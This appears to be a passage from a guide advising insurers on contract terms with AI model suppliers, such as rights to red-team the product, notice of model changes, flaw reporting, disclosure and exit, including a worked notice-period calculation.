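Law firms have responded to the OCC framework with advice on contracts. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests an AI addendum covering permitted uses, the supplier's use of customer data, material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. Steptoe and Greenberg Traurig recommend similar terms. The OCC does not require these terms, and law firms earn money from negotiating contracts, but most of the clauses address problems that deployers have already had.

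An audit right might let the insurer inspect the supplier's records without allowing a red team to attack the model, so the insurer should ask for a separate right to test.

| Clause | What the insurer should ask for | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test rights | Permission for named employees and hired testers to attack the insurer's product through a named account | A suspension in the middle of a test |
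| Model changes | Early notice, and access to both versions during the notice period | A new model going live before anyone has tested it |
| Findings from the insurer | A named contact and a deadline for a reply | A report that nobody at the supplier reads |
| Findings from others | A warning when someone reports a flaw that affects the insurer's product | Months of exposure to a flaw the supplier knows about |
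| Disclosure | Permission to inform supervisors, hired testers and anyone a flaw has harmed | A confidentiality clause that blocks a necessary warning |
| Exit | The right to leave if a new version fails agreed tests | Paying for a model the insurer can't safely use |

The notice period for a model change should cover the time the insurer needs to test, repair and retest. Suppose a full test takes 12 weeks of work, or four weeks for three testers. If the most difficult repair takes two months and the retest two weeks, the insurer needs about 15 weeks. With 30 days' notice, it would have to switch models just as the first test ended, before repairing anything. If the supplier won't offer more time, the insurer can plan to send all payments to clerks during the switch.

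"Material change" also needs a definition, because the supplier may think a small update doesn't count. The insurer could ask for notice whenever the supplier changes the model's version, filters or tool handling. The insurer can also rerun a few old attacks every night, which would reveal some changes the supplier didn't announce.

Suppliers have reasons to refuse some of these terms. An early warning about a flaw could help criminals if it leaks, so a supplier may prefer to fix the flaw before telling thousands of customers. A reasonable compromise is a warning that describes the danger and a temporary precaution, such as turning off image attachments, without explaining how the attack works.

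A large insurer may be able to negotiate all of this, but the broker with 40 employees will probably have to accept standard terms. The broker can still compare suppliers' terms before it buys and email the supplier for permission before its first test. If it buys a finished chatbot, it can ask the seller to get permission from the model's supplier, since the seller has the contract with the supplier and needs to test the chatbot too.
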